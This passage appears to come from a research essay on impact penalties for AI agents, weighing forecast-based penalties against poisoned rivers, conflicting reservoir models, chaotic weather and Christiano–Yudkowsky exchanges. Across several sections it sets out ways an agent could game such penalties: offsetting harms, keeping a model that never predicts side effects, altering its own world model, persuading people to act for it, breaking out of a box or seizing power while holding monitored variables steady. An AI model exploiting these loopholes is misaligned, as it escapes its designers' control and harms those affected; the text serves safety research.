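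The agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained to earn points completed their tasks but tended to cause large side effects. Adding a very simple penalty made them safe only in limited scenarios. The benchmark therefore shows that it is possible to compute a comparison of this kind in a chaotic world, but not that it will make an agent behave well. The comparison is also unusually easy there, because the patterns soon settle down or keep regrowing, so averages over time can stand in for probabilities. Nobody can run a country for a thousand more years with and without an agent before deciding whether to switch it on, so a real agent would have to rely on its own forecasts.

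### Poison and victims nobody can identify

The objection about the poisoned river, whose victims the agent can't identify, succeeds against some penalties based on forecasts and fails against others.

Suppose a million people drink from the river and the poison will kill about 100 of them, but nobody can say which. About 600,000 people die in the country each year, and that number typically varies by 5,000 either way.

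| What the forecast covers | If the agent does nothing | If it poisons the river | Probability shift | Expected extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one particular person dies of the poison | No | 1 chance in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| How many people die of the poison | 0 | About 100 | Almost 1 | 100 |
| How many people die in the country from any cause | About 600,000 | About 600,100 | About 0.008 | 100 |

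Suppose an act raises the risk of harm to each of a million people by 0.0001. A penalty that counted only the largest change in any one person's risk would be 0.0001, and the agent could go ahead. But the expected number of victims rises by 100, even though no victim is identifiable. A penalty could capture this harm by using a forecast of the number of victims or by adding up the extra risk to all million people. Greaves's wide definition of a foreseeable effect, which includes anything the act makes more likely, therefore suits a penalty better than a definition that requires the agent to know who will suffer.

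The robot's trip across the room also leads to deaths that nobody can identify, but it is as likely to prevent any given death as to cause it. The trip therefore doesn't change the expected number of deaths, so a penalty on that number allows the trip and forbids the poison.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the probability shift. The shift is under one per cent because the 100 extra deaths almost disappear in the normal variation of the national figures. Armstrong and Levinstein propose another penalty, based on how hard it would be to detect afterwards that the AI had been on. They compare an undetectable AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record and so probably had very little impact. But a hundred people can die of poison without anyone being able to detect their deaths in the statistics. For things that can be counted, such as deaths or houses, the difference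 between the two expected totals seems a better measure than the shift, because it doesn't shrink when the background gets noisier.

The difference between totals has its own loophole. An agent could poison 100 people and redesign a dangerous junction so that 100 fewer die in accidents, leaving the expected number of deaths unchanged. A designer could prevent this by tracking deaths from poison and from accidents separately. Unruh divides up harms in the same way to explain why it would be wrong for a community to buy an ambulance that runs people over. But the designer then has to decide which kinds of harm to separate, which again requires some judgment about what matters.

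### When forecasts conflict

So far the agent has had one forecast for each option. In complex cluelessness, the reasons conflict and there is no clear way to weigh them. For an agent, this could mean having two models that the evidence supports about equally well.

Suppose an agent manages a reservoir and can earn a reward of 10 by opening a gate to flush out a canal. Under one model, this leaves the chance of a flood downstream at 0.1, a shift of 0. Under the other, it raises the chance to 0.5, a shift of 0.4. If λ is 40, whether the agent opens the gate depends on how the penalty combines the two shifts.

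| Penalty based on | Size of the penalty | Score for opening the gate | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller shift | 0 | 10 | Opens it |
| The average | 8 | 2 | Opens it |
| The larger shift | 16 | −6 | Leaves it shut |

Taking the average assumes that the models deserve equal weight, and Greaves's donor couldn't justify the same step when she took the middle of her range. Here the agent should open the gate if the second model has a probability below 0.625 of being correct, and leave it shut if the probability is higher. If the evidence doesn't show which is the case, averaging hides that uncertainty.

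Penalising the smaller shift means that one model that predicts no shift is enough to remove the penalty, however many others predict a flood. An agent that builds its own models also has a reason to keep a poor one that never predicts side effects.

Penalising the larger shift is more cautious. Naiff and Goel similarly suggest that when two people disagree about how big a change is, the agent should treat an act as high-impact if either of them would. They add that overestimating impact is the safer mistake, since it only makes the agent less useful. Both points seem to apply to conflicting forecasts too, although Naiff and Goel don't discuss those.

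But the larger shift becomes harder to accept as the number of models grows. If each of 20 models independently has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless act, the agent will refuse about 88 per cent of harmless acts. If the agent must also allow for possibilities that nobody has thought of, some model will predict a catastrophe from almost any act, and the agent will be as inactive as it was when the penalty covered every butterfly effect. Mogensen doubted that reason could require a donor to judge each act by its lowest expected value. A designer has a better reason than a donor to be pessimistic, because an agent that stops can ask someone for guidance.

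Lindner and colleagues suggest that, instead of subtracting a large penalty from the reward, the agent should treat it as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with a reward for the task. A conflict between forecasts seems an equally good reason to ask. If the reservoir agent gives the two models even odds and asks someone who can find out which is right, it will open the gate only when that is harmless. Its expected score is then 5, compared with 2 for opening the gate without asking, so asking is worth up to 3.

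People may be unable to answer, however. Engineers might settle whether a gate will cause a flood, but nobody can settle whether saving more children from malaria will make the world better off in 2300. Asking then only moves the decision to somebody else. It also takes up people's time. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 1 per cent of them will ask 100 questions, and few people would think carefully about the hundredth. The wording of the questions matters too, because Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can get around some impact measures by persuading a person to act for it.

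Still, asking seems the best of the three options, and the agent could fall back on the larger shift when nobody replies. Naiff and Goel also propose that an agent should avoid high-impact acts whose value is low or very uncertain, such as restraining a person because it believes he might commit a crime. This rule would cover most serious cases of complex cluelessness without requiring the agent to resolve them.

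A penalty that ignores the direction of a change has one advantage under cluelessness. Suppose one model implies that opening the gate raises the chance of a flood from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other implies that it lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.1. Anyone who wanted to do what was best for the village would be clueless about whether to open it. But the chance shifts by 0.4 on both models, so the penalty is 16 whichever is right, and the agent leaves the gate shut.

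### Ignoring sensitive effects and bracketing

Friederich's way of separating simple from complex cluelessness suggests a different penalty, which would count only effects whose causal links would survive small changes in background conditions. Friederich argues that if we held people responsible for effects that depend on thousands of coincidences, they would be responsible for so much that we could no longer assess acts by their consequences. Designers face a similar problem when a penalty for such effects keeps a robot from moving.

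This filter handles the easy cases correctly. A vase breaks when a robot drives into it regardless of the weather, and poison kills people whether the agent pours it at noon or a minute later, so the penalty would count both effects. Which child is born depends on a few seconds' difference in timing, so the penalty would leave that out.

The filter fails when the agent knows the background conditions very well. Suppose that opening a window would send a storm to the village in only one of every 1,000 slightly different states of the atmosphere. The filter ignores this link because it is so sensitive to the exact state. But an agent that has measured the atmosphere well enough to know that it is in that one state can use the window to destroy the village. For that agent, opening the window changes the forecast from no storm to a certain storm.

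A designer could fix this by testing the link only against the conditions the agent considers possible. The share of those conditions in which the storm follows is then the probability the agent assigns to the storm, so the filter adds nothing to a comparison of forecasts.

Friederich's example of a fork in the road, where Alice doesn't know which way leads to the harbour, also has different implications for an impact penalty. If a robot faces two unlabelled valves, one of which floods the village, it has no more reason to turn one than the other, so choosing between them is a case of simple cluelessness. But the penalty for each valve is measured against doing nothing, and turning either one raises the chance of a flood from 0 to 0.5, which is a good reason to leave both alone.

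Bracketing, which sets aside the effects we are clueless about and chooses by the rest, carries over even less well. If the reservoir agent can't tell whether opening the gate makes a flood more or less likely, under bracketing it would set the village aside and choose by the 10 points for flushing the canal. The penalty was meant to restrain the agent's pursuit of those points. The agent would also have a reason to avoid studying the river, since what it learned might make it count a 16-point flood penalty that it could otherwise set aside.

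If a designer limited bracketing to effects so remote that all the forecasts are the same, such as the weather in 2300, there would be almost nothing to set aside, because the shifts in those forecasts are already close to zero.

### What happens when the agent foresees more

Better foresight can only help the woman at the roadside, but it makes an agent under an impact penalty incur large penalties for effects that previously incurred none.

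Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that the AI's limitations make their approach easier. If the AI can't predict a chaotic event, it will assign the event about the same probability whether it is on or off. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue about how much this helps. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that only answers questions. Its answer makes you sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Realising this, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

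Christiano replies that the sneeze doesn't change the probability of the hurricane. He supposes that the hurricane depends on a million small events, including the sneeze, and strikes if an odd number of them occur. Changing any one event then always creates or prevents the hurricane. But if even one of the other events is as random as a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is one half with or without the sneeze.

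His reply depends on how much the agent knows about the other events. If there are 1,000 of them and the agent predicts each with confidence c, the sneeze changes the probability of the hurricane by (2c − 1)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Confidence in each prediction | How much the sneeze changes the probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| 99% | 0.000000002 |
| 99.9% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.82 |

The sneeze goes from irrelevant to nearly decisive when the agent's predictions improve by less than one percentage point. With a million events, the agent would need to be far more accurate still. Christiano is surely right that nothing could predict a real hurricane from a sneeze, but some remote effects are much easier to predict.

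In an example from a commenter called Wedrifid, researchers ask an AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI predicts that the answer will amount to a proof, that the proof will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy, and that this will change the world in one of a few ways it can describe. Even refusing to answer would give the researchers information, so an agent that has to minimise its impact has a reason to intervene on a huge scale. Yudkowsky thinks a single predictable chain like this is enough to defeat Christiano's defence.

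Christiano's own version of the proposal avoids these chains by measuring impact only over the next hour and only outside a sealed box. The designers burn everything in the box except the answer, which they read once the hour is over. Yudkowsky asks whether the impact measure adds any safety beyond what the short deadline and the fire provide. Christiano answers that the measure discourages the AI from breaking out during the hour, but he is sceptical that anyone can define one for more general tasks.

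If an agent could predict everything, each of its forecasts would describe a single world, so comparing forecasts would be the same as comparing worlds. About half the time, driving the van would change the storm from certain to miss the village to certain to hit it, or the reverse. Almost every plan would then have a shift of 1 on most questions, and the penalty would again fail to distinguish between plans.

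One way out would be to calculate the penalty with a cruder forecast, which averages over the state of the atmosphere even if the agent knows it. But then the agent could use what it knows to steer the storm by opening a window, and it would receive no penalty because the crude forecast would show no change. Any forecast that leaves out some of what the agent knows has this loophole, but including all of it will eventually lead to a penalty for every action. Comparing probabilities works best for agents that can predict ordinary damage but not the weather a year ahead.

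### What the agent can exploit

In Greaves's road-crossing example, the unforeseen effects of helping an old lady are not aimed at anything, so it is reasonable to expect each possible good effect to be matched by an equally likely bad one. But an agent that chooses the highest-scoring plan from millions will tend to find plans whose effects the penalty misses, and there is no reason to expect those plans to do as much good as harm.

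*The mathematics of reduced impact* concedes that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping every variable on the designers' list steady. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore hope to choose so many variables that the AI can't start gaining that much power without disturbing some of them.

Yudkowsky expects the reverse, because the stasis incentive would lead the AI to build machines on a massive scale. Christiano replies that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task is worth at most 1, it will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. Designers then need only make sure that building such machines always carries a penalty above 1 and that some useful plan carries a penalty below 1.

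Comparing forecasts also weakens the stasis incentive. When the penalty for a trip's remote effects is 0.001 instead of 1,000, an agent gains almost nothing by controlling the weather. The incentive remains for effects the agent can predict, such as the fall in the death rate after it cures a disease.

Other loopholes have little to do with chaos. The agent calculates the penalty from its own model of the world, so it can lower the penalty by changing the model. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to do this is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward, because a changed model also helps the agent achieve goals in the world. Several agents can also have a large effect together even if each causes only a tiny shift. If each of 1,000 agents adds an independent 0.001 chance that the village floods, the total chance is about 63 per cent. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this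 risk and propose what they call a patch, making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence.

Wainwright and Eckersley warn against training agents on the same measure used to evaluate them, because the agents would learn to score well on it without learning to avoid side effects in general.

### Why a penalty need not rank outcomes

An impact penalty only has to keep an agent away from large changes, including some good ones, so its designers, unlike consequentialists, don't have to judge which of two futures would be better in the long run. Naiff and Goel add that the measure has to be accurate only for acts with small effects. For acts with large effects, it only needs to steer the agent away, and a rough stand-in for what people care about will often do. For example, we would regard the moon's disappearance as a large impact even if we didn't care about the moon itself, because of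 everything that would follow.

The drawback is that the agent also avoids large improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine the AI in their chemical plant finding a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while it works. It should obviously do so, but the penalty would discourage it. Similarly, seeding the clouds so that the storm misses the village produces the same shift as seeding them so that it hits. An agent whose job is to protect the village therefore needs a measure that distinguishes increases from decreases, at least in the number of destroyed houses, and somebody has to decide that fewer is better. That is easy for houses, but Greaves's donor could not say whether a larger or smaller population in 2300 would be better.
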